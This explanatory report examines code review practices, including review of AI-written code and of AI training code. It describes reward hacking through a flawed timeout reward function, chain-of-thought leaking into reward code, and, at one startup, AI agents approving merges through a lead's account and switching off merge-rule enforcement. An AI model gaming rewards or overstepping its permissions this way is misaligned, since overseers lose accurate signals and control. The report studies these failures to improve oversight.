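The test for haste, set at 200 lines an hour, uses the time between uploading a change and approving it because the tools didn't record reading time. A 400-line change counts as hasty only if it is approved within two hours. The test therefore misses reviewers who wait and then rush. The 60-line change from the first section, which waited two days for a two-minute reading, would not count as hasty because its approval took longer than 18 minutes. Lowering the threshold to 100 lines an hour made little difference to the results.

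Moved or generated code needs little reading, so McIntosh and colleagues go too far when they say that reviews flagged by their test were certainly rushed. A colleague may also have read the code at the author's desk before the upload, and a manager should ask whether this happened before worrying about a high review rate.

Approval within minutes is an even weaker sign unless the manager considers the size of the change. Ten lines take three minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. If the change only corrects a spelling mistake in a help page, a silent approval after 30 seconds is correct, and a comment would waste the author's time. The same 30 seconds would be alarming for a ten-line change to the code that controls who can see a customer's bank details.

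Self-approval usually means that nobody else reviewed the change, even though a coverage report based on the tool's review records will count it as reviewed. But a colleague may have approved an earlier version, with the author approving only a later edit, such as a typo fix, that required a new approval. The tool may not show this history, but the team can check what went unreviewed by comparing the version the colleague saw with the one that was merged.

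The absence of review comments is a weak sign of superficial approval because it is so common. Yang, He and Zhou (*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, 2026) cite earlier research in which 64.7 percent of pull requests had no review comments and 18 percent received little more than "looks good to me". Another study they cite put the rate of shallow review at 14 percent. If both studies described the same pull requests and no shallow review included comments, only about 22 percent of the reviews without comments (14 of every 65) would be shallow. The true share could be quite different, because the studies used different samples and definitions.

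Comments can mislead in the other direction, since discussion of one file doesn't mean that anybody read the others. Yang and colleagues studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files for AI coding agents and had at least one comment from someone other than the author. In 949 of them, reviewers were active but said nothing relevant to the instruction file. About 72 percent of all the pull requests received no substantive review of that file. Where humans did review the instructions, 18.9 percent of reviews were approvals without scrutiny. These files contain prose that tests can't check, so the rates may not apply to code.

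The chance of a long run of approvals depends on how often the reviewer normally asks for corrections. If a careful reviewer finds nothing to correct in 90 percent of changes, the chance that the next 20 will all pass is 0.9^20, or 12 percent, so such a run will occur fairly often in a year of reviews. If the usual figure is 70 percent, the chance is under 0.1 percent, and a run of 20 deserves a closer look. The count must use the reviewer's first response to each change, because almost every merged change ends in an approval. Even an unusual run may have a harmless explanation, or the reviewer may have grown used to approving AI-written changes because they usually work.

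Each sign of superficial approval can have an innocent explanation, so a team should use the signs to choose which reviews to check, not to accuse anyone. To test the signs, the team could take 20 fast approvals without comments on risky changes and 20 other approvals of similar changes, then ask a second person to review all 40 without knowing which group each came from. If that person finds far more defects in the first group, the signs are useful for that team. The second reviewer will also miss some defects, so the comparison doesn't measure what share of all defects the original reviews caught.

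### Testing with seeded defects

A team can test its own yield by seeding code with defects. Journals have tested peer reviewers similarly, by planting errors in manuscripts. Setting up the test for code takes some preparation.

1. Choose defects that resemble those the team has actually missed, for example by putting old bugs back into copies of the code. Leave out any that the compiler or the automated tests would catch.
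2. Ask two experienced developers who won't take part to confirm that each defect is real and that a reviewer could find it with the information available.
3. Decide in advance what counts as finding it. "This function looks fragile" shouldn't count if the defect is a discount that starts at the wrong customer level.
4. Assign the changes to reviewers at random. To compare two ways of reviewing, assign those at random as well.
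5. Record false alarms too, since a reviewer who questions every line will find most of the defects but waste the author's time.

A manager can learn almost nothing about an individual reviewer from a test with only a few defects. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found an average of about 35 percent of the defects in large changes. A reviewer with that detection rate has a 65 percent chance of missing any one defect of average difficulty, and a 12 percent chance of missing five in a row (0.65^5). A manager who took five misses as proof that someone hadn't read the code would wrongly accuse about one in nine such reviewers.

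For the whole team, 50 seeded defects give a usable estimate of yield. If reviewers find 25 of them, the yield is 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 defects, the margin shrinks to 7 points. Comparing two review methods takes many more defects. The next table assumes that one method has a yield of 60 percent and that the team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

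| Yield with the other method | Difference | Seeded defects needed for each method |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 points | 95 |
| 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 53% | 7 points | 783 |

In the earlier example, where a missed defect added five hours of work, a seven-point gain in defect detection would justify slowing from 400 to 150 lines an hour. Few teams could test for a gain that small, since even the 20-point comparison takes 190 hours of reading if each defect sits in its own 200-line change and reviewers read 200 lines an hour.

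Planting several defects for each reviewer saves time, but the results are no longer independent, because a skilled reviewer tends to find most of them. The required number of defects rises by a factor of *1 + (m − 1) × r*, where *m* is the number of defects per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between one reviewer's results. With five defects each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so 133 defects are needed instead of 95.

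Seeded defects can also show whether silent approvals are a useful sign of superficial review. However, a reviewer who finds the planted defect will comment on it, so silent reviews of seeded changes will always have a low yield. The team should instead compare each person's number of silent approvals on ordinary changes with that person's yield in the test.

A team can test reviewers most safely by planting defects in a copy of the code that can never reach users, but reviewers who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual. Planting defects in everyday changes is more realistic but riskier. The review tool must then block those changes from merging even if reviewers approve them, and a named person must keep a list of the defects and remove each one as soon as its review ends. The test should exclude code that controls access, payments or physical equipment, because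 a failed block could do serious harm.

Reviewers should agree beforehand to be tested with planted defects, although they needn't know which changes contain them. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had sent them deliberately flawed changes without their consent. Employees may find it hard to refuse, so managers should see only the team's results and never use them for pay or discipline. Each reviewer should learn privately, soon after the review, what the defect was and whether they found it.

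## Reviewing code written by AI

AI coding tools let developers submit changes faster than their colleagues can read them. At one company where the number of changes tripled, each reviewer commented on about as many as before, and most of the rest got either an approval without comment or no review. Reverts did not rise, but much of the harm that weaker review can do would not lead to a revert. Companies are also handing review to AI tools, although researchers know much more about how many changes these tools review than about how well they find defects.

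### A company that tripled its changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal to double merged changes per engineer within a year, and developers could use AI tools without a spending limit. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-authored.

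The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people at the company were submitting them. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Based on the paper's averages, the number of lines per reviewer rose roughly 2.4-fold.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a human-written review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Judging by the numbers of changes behind these percentages, reviewers do not seem to have stopped commenting. The table starts from 100 changes in early 2025, on the assumption that all the percentages have the same starting point.

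| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

The number of reviewers grew by half, but the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for commented reviews, and the extra code changes got a silent approval or no human review.

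Waiting times suggest the same limit. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For changes that a human reviewer commented on, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company merged changes faster overall by sending fewer of them through that kind of review.

Reviewers didn't treat AI-written changes more leniently than others. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the goal was announced, AI-labeled changes were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

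### Whether the lost review mattered

Reverts fell slightly as a share of changes over the period. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository in the week after an AI-written change than after another change. But they were also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that a slower decline is possible.

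One explanation is that the lost review had little value. Before the surge, about half of all changes were already approved without comment, and few of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird studied were about defects. Reviewers with time to comment on three changes a month may have picked the ones that most needed it, while AI tools took over remarks about names and formatting.

The other explanation is that the harm doesn't show up in reverts and quick fixes. Most of the defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius recorded affected only how easy the code was to work with. A team rarely reverts a change because it duplicates an existing function. The harm comes later, when someone corrects one copy and overlooks the other, and at this company that may be well after April 2026.

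The measure of follow-up fixes is also crude. It counts any bug fix the same developer makes in the same repository within a week of a change, related or not, and leaves out fixes by colleagues. Nearly half of all changes were followed by such a fix. The researchers estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and all changes by 1.8. Without records from the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

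A drop in commented reviews might barely raise the revert rate, even if review had been preventing serious defects. Suppose, as an illustration, that 5 percent of changes contain a defect that would lead to a revert, and that a commented review catches 40 percent of them. Commented reviews fell by 18 percentage points, so reverts would rise by 0.18 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.36 percentage points. He and colleagues estimate that reverts fell by 0.4 percentage points when developers adopted AI, a difference that could be due to chance. A small shift in the kind of work developers did could hide an increase of this size.

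The data make a large increase in outages and other obvious failures unlikely, but they provide almost no evidence about maintainability. A company could learn more by having a careful reviewer check a random sample of merged changes that no person had commented on. If the reviewer found no serious defects in 200 changes, probably fewer than 1.5 percent of all such changes would have a serious defect that a careful reviewer could detect (the 95 percent upper limit is about 3 ÷ 200).

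### When a recorded review isn't a person's judgement

Review coverage figures can overstate human review if AI agents act through people's accounts. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 263 merges at a financial technology startup whose rules required approval from someone other than the author. Every merge had an approval, but for 71 (27 percent) the only one came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Manji, who was the lead, had kept no record of which decisions he had left to the agent.

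He and colleagues removed reviews by accounts they identified as bots, but an agent's approval through a developer's account would probably still count as a silent human approval. A team can avoid this by giving each agent its own account and no access to people's login details. Agents also shouldn't have permission to change the merge rules. At Manji's startup, agents had switched off enforcement for individual merges.

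Human comments also need to be interpreted with caution. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 changes by AI agents with 5,574 by people in the same GitHub repositories. They found that people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones. But 26 percent of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed style check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. Such an instruction doesn't show whether the person read the code carefully.

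### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers may read less carefully as they get used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from GitHub projects over seven months. They were written by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Devin.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | Comparison |
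|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Approvals | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median delay before the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

The rise from 27.9 to 42.4 percent compares the two extremes and gives more weight to the most active reviewers. When the researchers split each reviewer's record in two, the approval rate rose by only 6.7 percentage points. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

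Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would keep inspecting as carefully. But reviewers can reasonably spend less time on code from a source that has proved reliable, and better code gives them less to comment on. The researchers did not measure code quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during the study.

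Reviewers are unlikely to have become more lenient in general, because in the same projects approvals of human-written changes fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, while approvals of agents' changes rose. This result is equally consistent with improvement in the agents and with habituation among reviewers.

In another test, the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did. This would be evidence against the explanation that the agents improved, but the review count rises with the date, and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects reliably.

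Repeated reviews of the same change could also explain the pattern. When a reviewer looks again at a corrected change, more time has passed since submission, and the reviewer usually makes fewer comments and is more likely to approve it. If people's later reviews included more of these repeat reviews, all the trends in the table would appear even if reviewers were just as careful as before. The researchers don't mention restricting the analysis to each reviewer's first response. The longer delay also doesn't show that reviewers read more slowly, because it includes the time a change waited.

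The typical reviewer had seen too few of an agent's changes to justify much trust in it. Suppose someone has reviewed 17 changes by an agent and none turned out to be defective. If 16 percent of the agent's changes were defective, a clean run of 17 would still happen about 5 percent of the time, because 0.84^17 is about 0.05. So at 95 percent confidence, the reviewer can only rule out defect rates above about 16 percent. A clean run of 100 would lower that limit to about 3 percent, provided the reviewer would have heard about any defects.

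A team can test for habituation by giving reviewers comparable seeded defects when they start reviewing an agent's changes and again a few months later. If reviewers find fewer defects the second time, the team should rotate them or slow them down. If they comment less but find just as many, the shorter reviews are probably justified.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

AI reviewers can comment on every change within minutes, but their value depends on how many defects they find that people or tests would have missed. Evaluation of these tools has only just begun, as He and colleagues note, and most of the evidence here comes from people who use them.

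For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who answered questions about AI comments, 54 percent said the comments missed some important issues at least half the time, while 42 percent saw nitpicking and 35 percent saw inaccurate comments at least that often. About three in ten said the tools regularly lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, or code and documentation outside the change.

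The weakness with outside context matters because AI-written code can look correct by itself. One interviewee described an AI-written fix for a mail program that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Both engineers at Manji's startup said their reviews had been useful when they checked a change against something outside it.

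These answers don't show what share of defects the tools catch, because developers can report a miss only if someone later finds the defect. The survey leaves out any defects that both the tool and the people overlooked. Of the respondents, 78 percent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent thought it had made them faster.

Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much developers used AI reviewers or saw their comments, but none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The researchers suspect that a heavy load leads people to adopt the tools. If so, the tools may save time, but not enough for their users to keep up as well as colleagues with fewer requests.

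An AI reviewer can even lower the total yield if people rely on it too much. When the AI reviews first, the combined yield is

*a + (1 − a) × h*

where *a* is the AI's yield and *h* is the share of the remaining defects that the person finds. Suppose a person working alone finds 40 percent of the defects, and the AI finds 30 percent.

| Share of the remaining defects the person finds | Combined yield |
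|---|---|
| 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 48% |
| 10% | 37% |

The person's share may fall because the AI has already found the easy defects, or because the person reads less carefully. If it drops below about 14 percent, the person and the AI together find less than the 40 percent of defects that the person would have found alone. In the survey, 46 percent of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after using AI.

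A team can measure an AI reviewer's yield with seeded defects, as it would for human reviewers. Large tests are more practical for an AI because they mainly take computing time instead of hours of reading. The team should use its own private bugs, since the AI may have seen public ones and their fixes in training. The team also has to count false alarms and repeat the test after each model update. To learn what the AI adds, the team should have people review some of the same changes with and without the AI's comments.

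### Merging low-risk changes automatically

A few companies, including OpenAI and StrongDM, have built software with little or no human involvement. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents forbid people to review the code. Meta replaces human review only for changes that it considers low-risk. Adams and colleagues describe its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which sorts changes by source and applies stricter checks to changes from less predictable sources.

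| Source of the change | Main conditions for merging without human review |
|---|---|
| Script that applies a fixed rule | Meta has approved the script, so individual changes need no AI review or risk score |
| Script that uses AI to write code | Each change passes safety rules, a risk score and an AI review |
| AI agent with standard instructions for a task | The same checks, plus no incidents from those instructions in 60 days, few reverts and a daily limit |
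| Person | An eligible author, a risk score among the lowest 5 percent by default, an AI review and a stricter final check |

A change written by an agent must normally have a risk score among the lowest 20 percent, or the lowest 50 percent if the instructions have a good safety record. The AI reviewer approves a change only if every part fits a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it detects a possible logic error or security problem, the change goes to a person. RADAR also excludes open-source code and code covered by financial reporting rules. After RADAR approves an agent's change, a person has some time to reject it before the merge.

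RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it handled had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Their median time in review was 35 percent lower than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports an impossible drop of over 330 percent in the median time to close a change.

The low incident rate mostly shows that Meta can identify safe changes, not that automated review works as well as human review. In Adams and colleagues' example for the risk model, the riskiest 10 percent of changes include 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent would then have less than a thirteenth of the riskiest group's incident rate, even if people reviewed both equally well.

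The revert rate may also look better than it is. The researchers divided the number of reverts by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. If none of those merged later, the revert rate per merged change would be just over half that of other changes, rather than a third. Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is a stronger argument for RADAR, although it relies on Meta's own judgement after the fact.

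To measure what it loses when RADAR approves changes on its own, Meta could send a random 1 percent of these changes to human reviewers before merging, without telling them that RADAR had approved them. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviews a day and an approval rate of 60 percent, that would be about 150 changes a day. If the reviewers found serious defects, Meta could tighten the rules for that type of change.

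A smaller team can start with scripts that apply a fixed rule, such as renaming a function everywhere. One careful review of the script can replace hundreds of nearly identical reviews, but a mistake in it will affect every file the script edits. Other low-risk changes may be numerous, but automating them saves little time on each because people already review them quickly.

### Asking more of authors

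In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers marked which remedies other than AI review they had used or seen, then chose the two most helpful. Moving work from reviewers to code authors was more popular than adding reviewers.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the top two | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the purpose and their decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
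| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Authors submit only finished changes | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The tool blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| The company offers training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

People could choose only from remedies they knew, so the last column gives a fairer comparison of common and rare ones. Training looks much better by that measure, although people who knew few remedies had little else to choose. These are opinions about helpfulness, and nobody has tested whether the remedies raise yield.

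Authors have good reason to do more of the checking. Among developers who could compare, 49 percent said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26 percent said less often. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors run an AI review and deal with its comments before asking a person to look. The author then sorts out the false alarms, and the reviewer gets a cleaner change. But this fails if the author just passes the comments to the AI that wrote the code. One interviewee described trying to coach an AI through review comments while the author took no responsibility, and said such changes now took up much more of their time.

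A short explanation in the author's own words is harder to delegate. The author can say why the change is needed, how they tested it and which part they are least sure of, and the reviewer can ask a question or two before reading the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who didn't reject changes merely because AI had written them. They wanted a limited scope, a reason tied to the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

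If changes still arrive faster than people can review them, the team can limit how many open changes each author may have, although this also delays useful work. In open-source projects, a strict limit can also keep out newcomers who would have become reviewers, and many projects set conditions instead. The same paper cites a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted changes and 74 percent required human involvement.

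A team short of reviewers should start with the work that authors can do, because its reviewers will still read just as much of the code. Next, it can add an AI reviewer and measure how much this raises the share of defects that the AI and human reviewers find together. Automatic approval should come later and only for changes where a missed defect would be easy to fix, and people should still review a random sample of them. For risky changes, limiting submissions is safer than having reviewers read faster to keep up with a growing queue.

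## Reviewing training code

Training code prepares data for an AI model and adjusts the model until it scores well. Most programs with a serious defect crash or produce a recognisably wrong result, but defective training code can run for weeks without an error and still produce a model that does not behave as its developers wanted. Careful reading catches only some of these defects, so a team also needs tests designed to catch them and, for risky changes, a small trial run.

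### Why the defects are silent

In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to train a model, the model attempts many tasks and a program called the reward function scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scores are wrong, training continues, the model learns whatever earns the faulty score, and the average reward rises just as it would if the scores were correct.

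Models also learn by imitating example conversations. A mask gives a weight of 1 to text the model should learn to produce and 0 to text that is only context. If the weights are wrong, the model learns to copy the context. Errors in data filters can be just as hard to notice. For example, a filter that drops all answers under 20 characters to remove junk also drops every correct "No", which may make the model long-winded.

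An ordinary test compares a program's output with the correct output, but nobody knows in advance exactly how a trained model should behave. If a new model flatters its users slightly more than the last one, the cause could be the filter, the reward, the mix of data or chance. Developers may notice only months later, when they have hundreds of changes to search through.

### A reward function with a defect

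Suppose a team is training a model to write programs. Each task has ten tests, and the team wants the reward to equal the share of tests the model's program passes.

```
function reward(program, tests):
    passed = 0
    finished = 0
    for each test in tests:
        result = run(program, test, limit = 10 seconds)
        if result is "timed out":
            skip to the next test
        finished = finished + 1
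        if result is "passed":
            passed = passed + 1
    if finished is 0:
        return 0
    return passed / finished
```

The last line of this code divides by the number of tests that finished, so a program can raise its score by running forever on the tests it would otherwise fail. A reviewer could easily approve the code anyway, because skipping a timed-out test looks fair when a slow machine may have caused the timeout, and the check for zero prevents a division error.

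| Model's program | Passed | Failed | Timed out | Reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gets everything wrong | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never finishes | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves most tests | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Solves three and hangs on the rest | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Only the last case exposes the defect. The function handles the first four correctly, and those are the cases most people would think to test. It even handles the program that never finishes, because it checks for zero.

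At 100 lines an hour, these 13 lines take about eight minutes to read. Reading them more slowly helps only if the reviewer asks how a model could score well without solving the task. Other checks depend less on the reviewer's imagination:

1. State a rule that must always hold, and let a computer try thousands of combinations. Here, turning a failed test into a timed-out one should never raise the reward. With eight passes and two failures the reward is 0.8, but if one failure becomes a timeout it rises to 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89.
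2. Train a small model briefly and plot something the reward function doesn't use. Suppose the model's programs at first pass five tests, fail four and time out on one, for a reward of 0.56. Later they pass five and time out on five, for a reward of 1.0. The reward chart looks like success, but the share of all ten tests passed is still 50 percent.
3. Read some of the attempts with the highest rewards. A person who opens 20 programs with full marks and finds endless loops in them doesn't need to understand the reward function to know that something is wrong.

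The fix is to divide by the number of tests and rerun any test that timed out because of the machine. This defect can go unnoticed in a small run if the model never finds the trick, though a larger model or a longer run might find it.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes another check, software that scans attempts during training for reward hacking, or tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic tested part of this system on realistic hacks, much as a team would test reviewers with seeded defects. That part flagged about 90 percent of the hacks often enough to count as a severe problem. It was unreliable on attempts that completed only the graded part of a task, which is close to what the timeout defect rewards. The 90 percent figure covers only kinds of hack that Anthropic already knew about.

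### Two errors that Anthropic disclosed

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good and hide what it is really doing. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still refrained from training on the chain of thought.

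Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected office work, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning but thinks it is plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

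Before training began, Anthropic had checked its training environments, which combine tasks with the code that scores them, for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. The check found many problems. Anthropic knows that it missed others, but has not measured what share it catches. The check was also poorly suited to finding this error, because a reward function can score every attempt sensibly even when it receives text it shouldn't.

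Anthropic says it had believed almost all the leaks were closed, then found more in further analysis. In August 2026 it estimated that the error affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, and 2.7 percent for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A news story carried by Webull says that the 2.7 percent is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1 percent.

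*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests two quick checks that might have exposed the error sooner. One is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. At 8 percent, about eight would contain a chain of thought, although the reader would have to know that it shouldn't be there. An earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, so reading 100 examples would almost certainly have missed it. The other check is to change only the chain of thought in an attempt and see whether the reward changes. Like the timeout check, this applies a fixed rule, and a computer can run it on every environment.

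Redwood Research, an outsider writing with hindsight, estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, and building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood also speculates that many groups were writing environments in parallel while no one was responsible for keeping the chain of thought out of all of them. If so, each reviewer could have read a change carefully and still assumed that someone else was enforcing the rule.

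The second error was in a mask's weights. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic built a dataset to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour. The model should have learned only from the report, but a bug gave every assistant message a weight of 1, so it was also learning to behave badly. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says the model did worse on harmlessness and sycophancy at this stage, and was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to go along with harmful text presented as its own words. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic restarted training from a point before the model had seen the dataset.

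Anthropic attributes the first error to a technical fault and the second to a bug in building a dataset, and blames neither on a hurried review. The cases therefore support using other checks alongside reading, but they aren't evidence that slower reading would have helped. The mask error also shows why it is useful to evaluate a model partway through training, since it had a large effect on the scores while there was still time to go back.

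### What developers report about review capacity

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic was merging in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

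If engineers in 2024 had read all code at 200 lines an hour, they would now have to read 1,600 lines an hour to review eight times as much code in the same number of hours. Anthropic doesn't publish its actual review rates or the share of changes that people read.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. Anthropic analyzed past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had already passed the company's existing checks, so catching a third is a useful gain, but the analysis doesn't include a count of false alarms. Bugs that cause website incidents are also easier to notice than a wrong reward, which may never cause a traceable incident.

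OpenAI and Google report similar shares of AI-written code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite an interview in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman put the share at 80 percent, and a speech in which Google's Sundar Pichai said that AI generates 75 percent of new code and engineers approve it. All three companies' figures are self-reported and may measure different things. Only Pichai mentions approval, and approval doesn't establish how closely anyone read the code.

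Individual employees have been blunter. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who placed the company on the third step of his AI adoption scale and "pushing toward 4". At the third step, automatic reviews do most of the checking and people intervene only for exceptions. These are personal accounts, and other teams at both companies may work differently.

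### Review in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can't see the review records for closed code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects on GitHub. They covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They separated out 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in one quarter.

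| Changes | Share that another person reviewed | Comments per thousand lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | About 80%, much as in early 2024 | 46% of the early-2024 level |
| AI use detected | Typically 8 points lower | 36% of the early-2024 level |
| Fleet accounts | Below 30%, from about 50% | Only 3–7% of changes had any line comments |

The eight-point gap between the first two rows disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes. The figure for fleet accounts also falls less, to a median of 40 percent, in the projects that were active throughout.

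Comments per thousand lines, like defect density, can fall just because there are more lines, so the large decline doesn't necessarily mean that people are commenting less. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If the code under review had grown by the same factor and reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate would have fallen to 35 percent of its old level. Reviewers in these projects may therefore have a fixed capacity for comments, as they seemed to at the company that He and colleagues studied. The line count also includes generated files, which need little comment.

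The researchers found traces of AI use in 17 percent of changes in the second quarter of 2026, but they couldn't detect AI-written code that a developer had pasted in or produced with a tool that leaves no trace. Many changes in the first row therefore probably contain AI-written code, as those in the second row do, which may be why comments fell in both.

This is only indirect evidence about closed laboratories. A company can require a reviewer for every change, and colleagues who sit together can discuss a change without leaving a comment, so review may be better there than in public projects. But AI writes far more of the code at these companies than the study could trace to AI in public projects, so their reviewers may be under more strain. The public code also includes many libraries and tools, but usually not the reward functions and data filters behind a commercial model.

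### Comprehension audits

If people can't comment on most of the code, a company could at least check that somebody understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training procedure. Each piece of work may consist of hundreds of code changes.

The auditors first study the code and its history without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice and ask how the work was designed, how the code behaves and how it could fail. Team members can use AI to find and display files but must answer in their own words. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone understands each important part. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because that is often beyond current science.

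The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release. The audit should not affect anyone's performance review.

The paper's first example, a fictional case drafted by an AI model and edited by the researchers, involves a defect similar to the timeout error. A team's program trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best score. The team leader says the program excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, they find that the code instead gives those runs the median score of the completed runs. Nobody knows whether the program has ever promoted a version from an unfinished run. The team fails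 the audit, although its tests were passing and every change had been reviewed.

In the second example, an engineer can't explain a six-point swing in a test result and reported the second run after a flawed analysis. The team still passes the audit because it can describe what it did and where its reasoning was weak. An audit can expose a team that doesn't know its own code, but passing doesn't mean the code is right.

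The case for comprehension audits depends largely on whether people need to understand the code at all. Some research groups want to automate AI research completely, and an AI reviewer could in principle check more code than any person. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be safe enough to replace human understanding. This is a good reason not to rely on AI review alone, but comprehension audits are also unproven because no company has tried them.

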